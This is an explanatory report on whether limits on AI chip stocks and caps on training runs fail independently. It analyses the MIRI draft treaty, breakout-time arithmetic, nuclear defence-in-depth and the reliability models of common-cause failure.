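# Do limits on AI chip stocks and limits on training runs fail independently?

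## What the two limits are, and what independent failure means

Proposals to limit the computing power used to build artificial intelligence (AI) often combine two kinds of limit. A stock ceiling restricts the chips that an actor, such as a company or a state, may hold. A run cap restricts the computation used to train one model, which is the process of adjusting the model's internal numbers using large amounts of data. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can track them more easily than they can track data or ideas.

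People who want both limits usually hope that the second will still work if the first fails. That holds only to the extent that the two fail for different reasons. A shared weakness, such as an incomplete list of chips, could make both fail at once, and the second limit would then require more inspection without adding much safety.

### Units and definitions

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP used in a training run measures the run's size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A chip works faster when each number takes up fewer bits. The H100, a data-centre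 chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and roughly half that in 16-bit.

Actors own mixtures of chips, so it helps to count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. It measures computing speed relative to an H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also matter for training, so two stocks with the same total may not be equally useful.

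A run cap is the maximum number of FLOP a training run may use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets it at 10^24. Many rules that mention FLOP are weaker, because they let a developer exceed the threshold if it registers, tests or reports.

Stock ceilings come in three forms. The first limits all the chips an actor holds. The second limits only the chips outside monitored sites, so an actor may own a very large stock if inspectors can see how it uses them. This form depends heavily on the chip registry, the official record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where. Chips in the registry and open to inspection are declared chips, and all others are undeclared. The third limits cluster size, the number of chips an owner may join into one machine.

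*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) distinguishes treaties that limit how many weapons a country may possess, such as New START between the United States and Russia, from rules on how a country may use a weapon. A ceiling on chip stocks resembles New START, while a cap on training runs is a rule on use, since the same chips may lawfully do many other things. Lamberth and Scharre found that rules that allow a weapon's use in some cases and forbid it in others have historically done worse than outright bans. But their main examples, air bombing and submarine warfare, come from wartime, and a peacetime cap with inspectors would work under easier conditions.

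### The time formula and breakout time

A single formula connects the two limits:

time = FLOP of the run / (chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of time in use)

The last term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. Fifty per cent is a common working figure, and Scher and colleagues use it, together with 8-bit arithmetic, in their cost estimates. Under these assumptions, sixteen H100s deliver 16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 6.3×10^7 seconds, about two years. Ten thousand H100s finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days.

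| H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The times in the table are rough. They double in 16-bit arithmetic, and if chips are busy 30% of the time instead of 50%, the 117 days become 195. Faster chips shorten the times in proportion, which is why chips are counted in H100-equivalents. The formula also assumes that all the chips work as one machine, and making them do so gets harder as their number grows or they sit further apart. It covers only the run itself, not the months an actor spends gathering hardware, preparing data and making failed attempts. A FLOP total also doesn't determine what the finished model can do, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training computation yields, has risen over time.

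Breakout time is how long an actor that abandons the rules needs to finish a forbidden run. The term comes from nuclear non-proliferation, where it usually means the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. A run cap alone does not lengthen breakout time. An owner of 100,000 H100s can obey a cap of 10^24 FLOP for years, then drop it and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks. The stock ceiling is what lengthens breakout time, and the formula can be solved for the ceiling that a chosen breakout time requires. For a run of 10^26 FLOP to take at least a year, an actor may hold no more than about 3,200 H100s, and for a run of 10^24 FLOP, no more than 32.

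Whether a breakout time is long enough depends on how quickly other states can notice a forbidden run and agree on a response. If they would need 60 days to notice it and 90 more to agree, a breakout time of 117 days is too short.

How much a chip ceiling slows a training run depends on which chips it covers and whether it limits how they are joined. An actor with 50,000 declared H100s and 200 undeclared ones would need about 16 years to perform 10^26 FLOP in secret on the 200, but only 23 days if it expelled the inspectors and used the declared chips. A ceiling on chips outside monitored sites therefore guards against the secret run but does almost nothing to slow the open one. Only a ceiling on the total stock, or on how the declared chips are joined, can do that. Cluster limits delay a run only while the clusters stay separate. Ten clusters of 1,000 H100s would each need 3.2 years for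 10^26 FLOP, but an owner who linked them into one machine would need 117 days plus the time taken to link them.

All of these calculations assume that the number of chips is known. If an actor holds more chips than the registry lists, its breakout time is shorter than inspectors have calculated.

### Defence in depth

Safety engineers call the stacking of safeguards defence in depth. The standard account, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, describes five levels, each of which takes over when the one before it fails. First, conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation. Second, control systems correct faults that occur anyway. Third, safety systems handle the accidents the designers planned for. Fourth, accident management limits severe accidents. Fifth, off-site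 emergency response reduces the harm from a release of radioactive material.

The group called the independence of the levels "a key element" of the scheme. It warned that a fire, flood or earthquake could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. An event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once is a common-cause failure. Joint failure means that every safeguard against a given violation fails, whether from one cause or several.

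Two safeguards fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Suppose each misses one violation in ten. If they are independent, both miss one in a hundred. If whatever defeats the first always defeats the second, both miss one in ten, so the second adds no protection. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between.

The Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 is a well-known case of many safeguards failing from one cause. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the power for that comes from outside lines, with diesel generators on site as the backup. Slides by Tokai University (2025) list six outside lines, all of which the earthquake cut, and twelve emergency generators, of which the tsunami stopped all but one, at Unit 6. The generators were exposed to the same flood. If each had instead failed independently with a chance of one in ten,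 the odds of losing at least eleven would have been about one in nine billion. Operators at Units 1 to 4 also lost their instruments, so the flood took away their means of monitoring the accident as well as their means of stopping it.

Nuclear Engineering International judged that the plant's engineered systems had held up remarkably well, even far beyond their design conditions. It blamed a rudimentary use of defence in depth, and named the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working when any one component breaks. A plant can meet that rule even if one wave would flood all its generators. SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, which summarises the agency's later inquiry, lists the remedy as independence, redundancy, diversity and protection at every level.

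Redundancy is not the same as independence. Twelve generators are twelve copies of one safeguard, and two audits of the same chip registry are two copies of one check. A run cap is a different safeguard from a stock ceiling, but if the inspectors who enforce the cap use that same registry to decide where to look, a missing entry can hide violations of both limits. Where independence is out of reach, nuclear engineers use other protections. No separate level of protection can help if a reactor's pressure vessel fails suddenly, so the IAEA group recommended careful choice of materials, periodic inspection and extra margins of safety. For compute limits, the equivalent of a margin would be a ceiling set well below the one the breakout calculation requires.

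### Accidents and opponents

Nuclear safety deals mostly with accidents, and compute limits can fail by accident too. A company can lose track of a chip shipment, or underestimate a training run's total compute and finish above the cap. An accidental breach can provoke retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. They conclude that rules that are easy to break by accident are harder to maintain. A run cap therefore needs a precise counting rule, so that an overrun of a few per cent does not look like the start of a breakout.

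Unlike a flood, someone who wants to train a forbidden model can study the safeguards first and choose the route that defeats the most of them for the least effort. That route will often exploit a weakness the safeguards share. Past failure rates are then a weaker guide, because an opponent can deliberately combine failures that would rarely coincide by chance.

Gregoire observes in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that fences, walls and other barriers against thieves and saboteurs are not independent layers, since each only detects or delays an intruder and all depend on a response. Compute limits have much the same structure. The stock ceiling lengthens an actor's breakout time, and verification of the run cap detects violations. Neither stops anyone unless some government acts on the warning, so unwillingness to respond would defeat both, even with an accurate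 registry and honest inspectors.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

The question became practical during 2026 because people inside the AI industry began asking for a slower pace. On 30 November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published his second essay on the subject. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but he still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The wait he proposed is measured in days and would apply whatever the size of the training run or the chip stock. Some AI company employees want to go further. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to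 ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the supporters of a US bill to ban superintelligence.

Governments are now talking about AI, but so far not about compute. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported commitments include no cap on chips or training. At the same summit, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes,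 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

No state appears to have adopted either limit as a hard cap. Laws in force that contain FLOP thresholds, such as the European Union's AI Act, use them to trigger duties. The US bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* would do the same, sending any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing programme. The superintelligence ban defines its target by capability, and the official summary by Sanders and Casar gives no FLOP or chip figure. The ban would, however, create a permit system for advanced AI development, with what The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* calls an "adaptable and rolling threshold". A regulator that refused every permit above a certain size would in effect be capping training runs.

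LegisLetter's *S. 4214* describes a bill to halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres, which would restrict where new chips can go but not how many an owner may hold. The closest any government has come to a limit on chip stocks is probably the US export rule of January 2025, which set quotas on the AI chips that most countries could buy. The Commerce Department withdrew it that May, days before companies had to comply. If the president vetoed a new US bill, overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks would be pretty hard to get at current levels of concern. Neither limit has been in force anywhere, so there is no record of how either one fails, and estimates have to draw on nuclear safety, arms control and the enforcement of chip export rules.

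## Listing what each limit depends on

To find out whether two limits can fail together, an assessor needs the exact wording of both, because weak points are often in the definitions and exceptions. For each limit, the assessor lists what has to hold for it to stop or expose a violation. Anything on both lists is a possible source of common-cause failure. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a good text to practise on, since it contains both limits and puts a number on almost everything. Scher and colleagues call those numbers guesses that need further study.

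### The run cap

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the further training of a model after its main run, above 10^23 FLOP. The draft counts any training of an older model as post-training, so the lower limit also applies to further training of the 50 to 100 models that, by the authors' count, developers had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models are publicly downloadable and cannot be recalled, so the draft is meant only to prevent large modifications.

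A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs permission. The developer gives its code, training data and an estimate of the total FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would carry out the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before the run starts, and they check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The agency can also authorise runs above the 10^24 FLOP cap for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

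The cap on training runs works only if someone can count the operations in a run. The draft uses the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to longer or shorter number formats. Inspectors also need to know that the site exists and be able to enter it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that unmonitored chips would remain a problem, especially large covert clusters that ignore the thresholds. The run cap thus depends on a count of chips, although Article IV never mentions one.

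### The stock ceiling

Article V concerns covered chip clusters, which the draft defines as any set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than their 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have fast links between them (more than 25 gigabits per second between machines), or work together on a task. Two of the common eight-chip H100 servers in one building stay within the limit, and a third makes the set a covered cluster. The memory test is meant to stop an actor from spreading a forbidden run over several small sets with a lot of memory each.

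States must keep every covered cluster at a site they have declared to the agency and opened to inspection. They have 120 days to find their clusters, list them and bring them into such sites. The register records the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. States must update it at least every 90 days. A state that wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the agency has certified their destruction, so a state cannot account for missing chips by claiming they were scrapped.

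Sets of 16 or fewer chips may stay off the register, provided that nobody joins them together, rotates them among sites to avoid monitoring or uses them for forbidden training. States need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale. The paper predicts that few loose chips will remain once the large clusters are registered. Still, those chips could be combined into a hidden cluster, and inspectors looking for one would have to rely on sales records and intelligence to trace them.

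Article V sets a 120-day deadline for all covered clusters, but an appendix on finding chips allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A cluster of just under 100 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 118 days. If the first search missed it, it could finish six such runs before the two years ended.

### Production, chip use and the power to change the numbers

Article VI is meant to keep the register accurate as factories make new chips. The agency would monitor factories from processor and memory production through final assembly, then follow each chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Production must stop where monitoring is impossible. Members may normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. The rules for manufacturing equipment are stricter, because a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. Even equipment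 sales between members need the consent of both the United States and China.

Article VII covers chip-use verification at the declared sites. The agency may use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, or mechanisms on the chips themselves. Operators may have to declare what their chips are doing, and the agency can have some of that work rerun to check. It can also restrict the hardware. Training with 2025 methods needs far faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can confine a cluster to permitted work. *Chip Use Verification*, another version of the article on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places the reruns at the international agency's own facility, so the check depends less on equipment the inspected party controls.

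When the agency cannot tell what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off and inspectors must verify that they stay off. This fallback needs people and access but little technology, so it could still work if the monitoring equipment failed, provided the agency admitted that it could not tell what the chips were doing.

Article III gives the final say on all of this to an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China. Each state can veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's head can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The authors value the veto because it prevents either state from loosening the limits alone, but it also lets either state block a tightening. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less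 computation, one veto would leave both limits out of date.

Article X allows surprise inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. The council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would also run their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence, and the veto does not apply to this. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence of a violation may act alone without waiting for the council, starting with sanctions and using sabotage or military strikes only as a last resort. The council reviews the action for compliance.

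### The dependency table

The table lists what each limit depends on. Its first eight rows cover the parts of the agreement that an assessor should check in any proposal of this kind. The last three rows show where the two lists differ, along with one further dependency that follows from how MIRI chose its numbers.

| Dependency | Stock ceiling (Article V) | Run cap (Article IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a cluster | Decides which chips an owner must declare | Decides which sites inspectors can check for forbidden runs |
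| H100-equivalent unit | Fixes the size of the 16-chip line | Affects how long a hidden run takes, though the cap itself is in FLOP |
| Chip registry | The record against which inspectors check compliance | Inspectors use it to decide where to look |
| Site access | Needed to count chips | Needed to approve and watch runs |
| Inspectors | Check the register and accompany transfers | Review code and approve runs |
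| Monitoring technology | Without it, a declared site is unmonitored in practice | Needed to tell training from other work |
| Power to change thresholds | US-China council, with a veto for each | Same council, same veto |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, sabotage or force by governments | Same governments, same means |
| Tracking of chip production | Needed to prevent new hidden clusters | Matters only through the registry |
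| FLOP counting rule | Not needed | Decides whether a run exceeds the cap |
| Estimate of how large a dangerous run is | Used to choose the 16-chip line | Used to choose the cap |

Each of the first eight rows has an entry for both limits, but some rows matter more than others. A failure of site access, inspectors, the council or enforcement damages both limits directly, because the same people do the same job for both. The agency is partly separated, with one division for tracking chips and another for verifying their use. But both divisions answer to one head, who can disband either, and both draw on a budget that the United States and China set and fund.

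The first three rows, however, affect both limits, because Article V uses the cluster definition, the unit and the registry directly, and errors in them carry over to the run cap. If the registry omits a site with 1,000 H100s, that site avoids both the ceiling and the approval procedure for training runs, and it can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

The draft measures the two limits in slightly different ways. It defines an H100-equivalent by speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but the authors' estimate that sixteen H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP assumes 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same run would take four years. Either assumption is defensible, but an assessor should convert both limits to the same arithmetic before comparing them.

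In the MIRI draft, the two limits mostly cover different chips, so many violations require defeating only one limit. Inspectors monitor training runs on declared chips, and the ceiling restricts the rest. Suppose monitoring technology fails at a declared site with 50,000 H100s because the operator has found a way to disguise training as permitted work. The run cap has failed, and the ceiling doesn't help because it doesn't restrict declared chips. If someone instead keeps sixteen H100s in a garage, where no inspector watches for training, only the ceiling slows the owner down.

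The two limits overlap mainly in their reliance on whistleblowers. An engineer can report a forbidden run without knowing whether the chips are registered, and an electrician can report a hidden data centre without knowing what it computes. Article X protects both whistleblowers, and an assessor could fairly treat their reports as two partly separate chances of detection.

### Unmonitored chips and the world total

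People sometimes describe the draft as a limit on chip stocks in general, but it limits only the chips outside monitored sites.

The closest provision to a limit on the total stock is a paragraph in Article VI that lets the council cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. Such a cap works slowly. If factories could make at most a million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasted four years, the world's stock would settle at about four million, whatever its starting size. The paragraph is optional, and because the council acts by consensus, either member could block its use.

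Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement in which governments would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. They write that a state that broke it might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they think monitoring can work and because chips have uses worth keeping. Keeping the chips makes the breakout time very short, about three hours to 10^24 FLOP for an owner of 100,000 declared H100s.

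The draft tries to prevent this by making withdrawal difficult. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. This helps only if the state follows the withdrawal rules. The authors mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the text on withdrawal. Article VII allows remote deactivation as one possible verification tool. Without remote deactivation, enforcement would be the only response to an open breakout.

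### The dispute over sixteen chips

When MIRI published the draft, one reader objected that a limit of 16 H100-equivalents seemed a bit too low, since the largest models trained by then had not caused a catastrophe. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest training runs at the time took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match that, assuming each chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s and is in use half the time.

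The reader suggested choosing the number of chips so that a small cluster would need about 50 years to match the leading models. To allow for better methods, the reader assumed that future developers would need only a tenth of the computation, 5×10^25 FLOP. Spreading this over 50 years gives about 3.2×10^16 FLOP/s, which is 64 H100s at the same rate of use.

One author replied that developers had begun to train in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles each chip's speed and cuts the 2,000 years to about 1,000. More importantly, the cap in the draft is 10^24 FLOP, not 5×10^26, which the author thought largely explained the disagreement. To reach the cap, 64 H100s need six months instead of two years.

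The reader's allowance for better methods also looks small. The draft cites a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, which gives a tenfold gain in just over two years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, so the reader's figure of 64 is reasonable only if those restrictions work.

The reply's arithmetic is sound, but it moves the dispute to the choice of 10^24. MIRI chose that number out of caution. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, so MIRI set the cap somewhat below what the near-frontier models of 2025 had used. It describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough, given the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement begins. If the gamble fails, the cap permits a dangerous run.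 The sixteen-chip ceiling then fails too, because MIRI chose it partly to make a run of that size impractically slow. The estimate of how large a dangerous run is therefore appears in both columns of the table.

MIRI had other reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident, and MIRI thought a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. It still leaves open a cut to eight, which would double the time needed for a 10^24 FLOP training run to four years. MIRI also admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. An inspector might therefore prefer a limit of 64, which would be easier to check but would delay training runs less. Even clusters of that size would be difficult to find.

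### Two other proposals

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes caps on both training and running AI systems. Its chapter "How to not build AGI" sets them at 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which a model runs. Governments could adjust both caps, and developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

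The second cap limits how fast a system may produce its output, not how many chips a company may own. Its threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s is the full 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100s, but an owner of a million H100s could comply by running many separate models. The cap therefore does not lengthen breakout time. However, it applies to the same model as the training cap, so if a developer secretly trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the limit on its running speed could still reduce the danger. This makes the cap closer to a true second layer of protection than what the MIRI draft provides.

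Aguirre's proposal changes several rows of the table. The definition of a cluster and the H100-equivalent would no longer set a legal threshold. The proposal would also reduce the need for site access and inspectors, because the checking would run through the few companies that make and supply the chips. Built-in features could report each chip's location, restrict which other chips it connects to, and disable it when its licence runs out. Oversight could then consist of automatic reports from the hardware, without direct access to models or data.

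In Aguirre's plan, both caps depend mostly on the same monitoring technology, so someone who learned to defeat the security on the chips could break the training cap and the speed cap together. Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of this technology. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass current protections. Based on estimates by the policy researcher Onni Aarne and colleagues, they expect strong versions to take another two to five years to develop. If they are right, the two caps would share a serious weakness for at least the first few years.

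The higher cap makes the registry less critical. Keeping MIRI's two-year delay for a run of 10^27 FLOP would allow 16,000 H100s outside monitored sites, a thousand times as many as in the draft. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors could enforce this limit with far more confidence. But the higher cap also lets developers train much larger models. Aguirre's cap is twice the size of the largest runs in the objector's calculation, so it would not have stopped any of them.

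Aguirre also counts computation more broadly than the MIRI draft does. Keep the Future Human includes the computation used to prepare the data as well as to train and fine-tune the model. If another AI system produced the training data, the computation behind that system's output counts too, back to the point where a human made a significant change. The MIRI draft counts only processes that adjust a model's parameters, so large computations used to produce data would probably fall outside its cap. Aguirre's rule covers them, but inspectors would have to reconstruct a model's history, sometimes across several companies.

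*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the advocacy group ControlAI, also combines a FLOP cap with a FLOP/s cap. For any such pair, the assessor has to establish what the FLOP/s cap applies to. If it limits a running model, it changes the table as Aguirre's does. If it limits the hardware in one data centre, it caps cluster size, so the cluster definition, the registry and the right to enter sites all matter again. A cap of this second kind delays a forbidden run as long as the owner cannot link several data centres, but it does not limit how many data centres the owner has.

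ControlAI's later paper *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* criticises a cruder restriction on hardware, a domestic ban on new data centres. It argues that such a ban would not stop superintelligence, because the companies' goal is superintelligence and not the buildings. It prefers a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country is left stranded. Both limits also depend on how many countries take part, since neither a chip ceiling nor a run cap binds developers outside those countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, they think the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

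## Estimating the chance that both limits fail together

The dependency table shows what the two limits share, but not how often a shared weakness would defeat both. To estimate that, an assessor first has to identify the violations that both limits would have to miss.

### Two routes to a forbidden run

The MIRI draft illustrates that a forbidden training run on undeclared chips has to get past only the ceiling on chip stocks, while one on declared chips has to get past only the monitoring that enforces the cap on training runs. A ceiling on the total stock would also slow a run on declared chips but would not reveal it.

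The two limits therefore mostly complement each other, since each covers a route that the other leaves open. Redundancy requires separate evidence about the same route, so that one source can catch what another misses. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly treat checking the declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared uses as separate goals, and look for several ways to achieve each.

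Suppose, with invented figures, that a forbidden training run goes undetected 5% of the time on declared chips and 30% of the time on hidden chips. Multiplying the two gives 1.5%, the chance that two separate runs, one on each kind of chip, both go undetected. An opponent needs only one run and will choose the hidden chips, so 30% of violations go undetected. Better monitoring of declared chips that cuts the 5% to 1% would not change this opponent's chances.

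An opponent could also try both routes at once. At least one run would then go undetected about 34% of the time, but inspectors would catch at least one about 98% of the time. Trying both makes sense only if getting caught on one route does not lead inspectors to the other.

A company with a large declared data centre and no secret supply of chips can break the training cap only on its declared chips, so better monitoring of those chips reduces the risk from that company. A state with its own intelligence service and chip industry can probably use either declared or secret chips, so the risk from a state depends on whichever route is more likely to succeed.

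The two limits can still be very valuable as complements. Without a stock ceiling and a search for hidden chips, the 30% would rise to nearly 100%, and a determined opponent could get around good monitoring of declared chips by using undeclared ones. But the chance that both limits fail together is not as small as it would be for two independent checks on the same route.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

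Engineers draw this kind of structure as a fault tree. They put the event they want to prevent at the top and work down to the failures that could cause it. They join failures with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to cause the event, and with an AND gate if they must all happen together.

In a simplified fault tree for compute limits, the top event is that an actor completes a forbidden training run. An OR gate connects it to three branches, so any one of them is enough to cause it. In the first, governments do not act on a warning. In the second, monitoring misses a run on declared chips and no staff member reports it. In the third, the inspectors' chip inventory misses hidden chips and human sources miss the hidden site.

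A cut set is a group of failures that together cause the top event. It is minimal if the top event no longer follows once any member is removed. This tree has three minimal cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Route |
|---|---|
| Governments do not act | Both |
| Monitoring misses the run; staff stay silent | Declared chips |
| Inventory misses the chips; human sources miss the site | Hidden chips |

Two safeguards are redundant if their failures appear in the same minimal cut set. Monitoring of declared chips and the chip inventory never share a cut set in this table, so they are complements. The cut set with a single member deserves the most attention because no other safeguard can make up for that failure. If governments fail to act on one warning in ten, the regime cannot stop more than 90% of violations, even with perfect detection.

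A common-cause failure adds another single-member cut set to the fault tree. Suppose one state agency buys the hidden chips through channels that leave no record and also controls everyone who works with them. Its secrecy defeats both the inventory and the human sources. The assessor has to include this shared cause in the tree as its own failure, because a tree that lists only the separate failures makes the two safeguards look more reliable together than they are.

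Engineers usually estimate the chance of an accident by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would cause it. This is a good approximation when each probability is small, and it suits a company that exceeds the cap by mistake. For an opponent who can choose a route, the estimate should instead be the probability for the worse of the two routes plus the probability of failures that affect both.

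### The beta factor

The simplest way to put a number on a common cause is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into a share β that comes from the common cause and a remainder that is independent. If two similar components each fail with probability Q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two inspection teams each miss one violation in ten, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same violation is 0.01. If a fraction β of each team's misses comes from a cause that affects both teams, that chance rises to about 0.018 when β = 0.1 and about 0.053 when β = 0.5. Adding more teams reduces only the independent part, so even with a hundred teams, the chance that all of them miss cannot fall below βQ, where Q is each team's miss rate. When β = 0.1, that minimum is 0.01.

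The common cause also matters more as the checks improve. If each team misses only one violation in a hundred and β is still 0.1, the chance that both miss the same violation is about 0.0011, eleven times what it would be if the teams were independent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the common cause, which can be a minor part of the risk when both checks are poor.

The model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, explains that the model assumes the common cause makes every component in the group fail. PTC's version also leaves out cases where several components fail independently. This matters little for very reliable parts, but for the two inspection teams it would drop almost half of the 0.018.

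The model also suits groups of similar components, such as pumps from the same manufacturer with the same maintenance schedule. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, have discussed revising their guidance on how to define these groups, because modelling uncertainty can lead analysts to overstate the potential for common-cause failure. A chip inventory and a network of informants are much less alike than two pumps, so a single value of β for both would be arbitrary, and an assessor needs to estimate each shared cause directly.

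### Why separate checks miss the same cases

Two checks can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some violations are harder to find than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. The same argument applies to inspectors.

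Call the chance that a randomly chosen check misses a particular violation its difficulty. For any one violation, two separately conducted checks may fail independently. But an assessor does not know in advance which violation will occur, and has to average over all of them. The result is

P(both fail) = mean² + variance

where the mean and variance are those of the difficulty. The mean squared is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, so two checks of the same type always do worse than independent checks, unless every violation is equally hard to find.

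Suppose 90% of violations are easy to detect, and each of two checks misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard to detect, and each check misses 55% of them. Each check then misses 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10% of all violations. If the checks failed independently overall, 1% of violations would get past both. If they fail independently only within each group, 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% get past both, more than three times as many.

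The reason is that a miss makes it more likely that the violation is hard to detect. Before any check, the chance that a violation is hard is 10%. Hard violations account for 55% of misses, so once a check has missed a violation, the chance that it is hard rises to 55%. The next check then misses it with probability 0.325 instead of 0.10. This happens even if the two inspection teams share no staff, information or equipment.

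Eckhardt and Lee found that a low failure rate does not imply independent failures. In one of their hypothetical examples, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. If they failed independently, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but it reduces the rate by about two orders. Getting the rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, while five would be enough if failures were independent.

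Differences in how hard runs are to detect also make a stock ceiling less useful, because the extra time it gives inspectors helps only against runs that their methods can detect. Suppose the ceiling stretches each forbidden run to a year, and inspectors have an average chance of 20% of noticing a run in any month. If the months were independent, only 7% of runs would escape notice. But the 20% could be an average over two equal groups of runs, one that inspectors notice with a chance of 40% a month and one that they cannot detect at all. In that case, about half of all runs would escape notice.

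### The Knight-Leveson experiment

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment.

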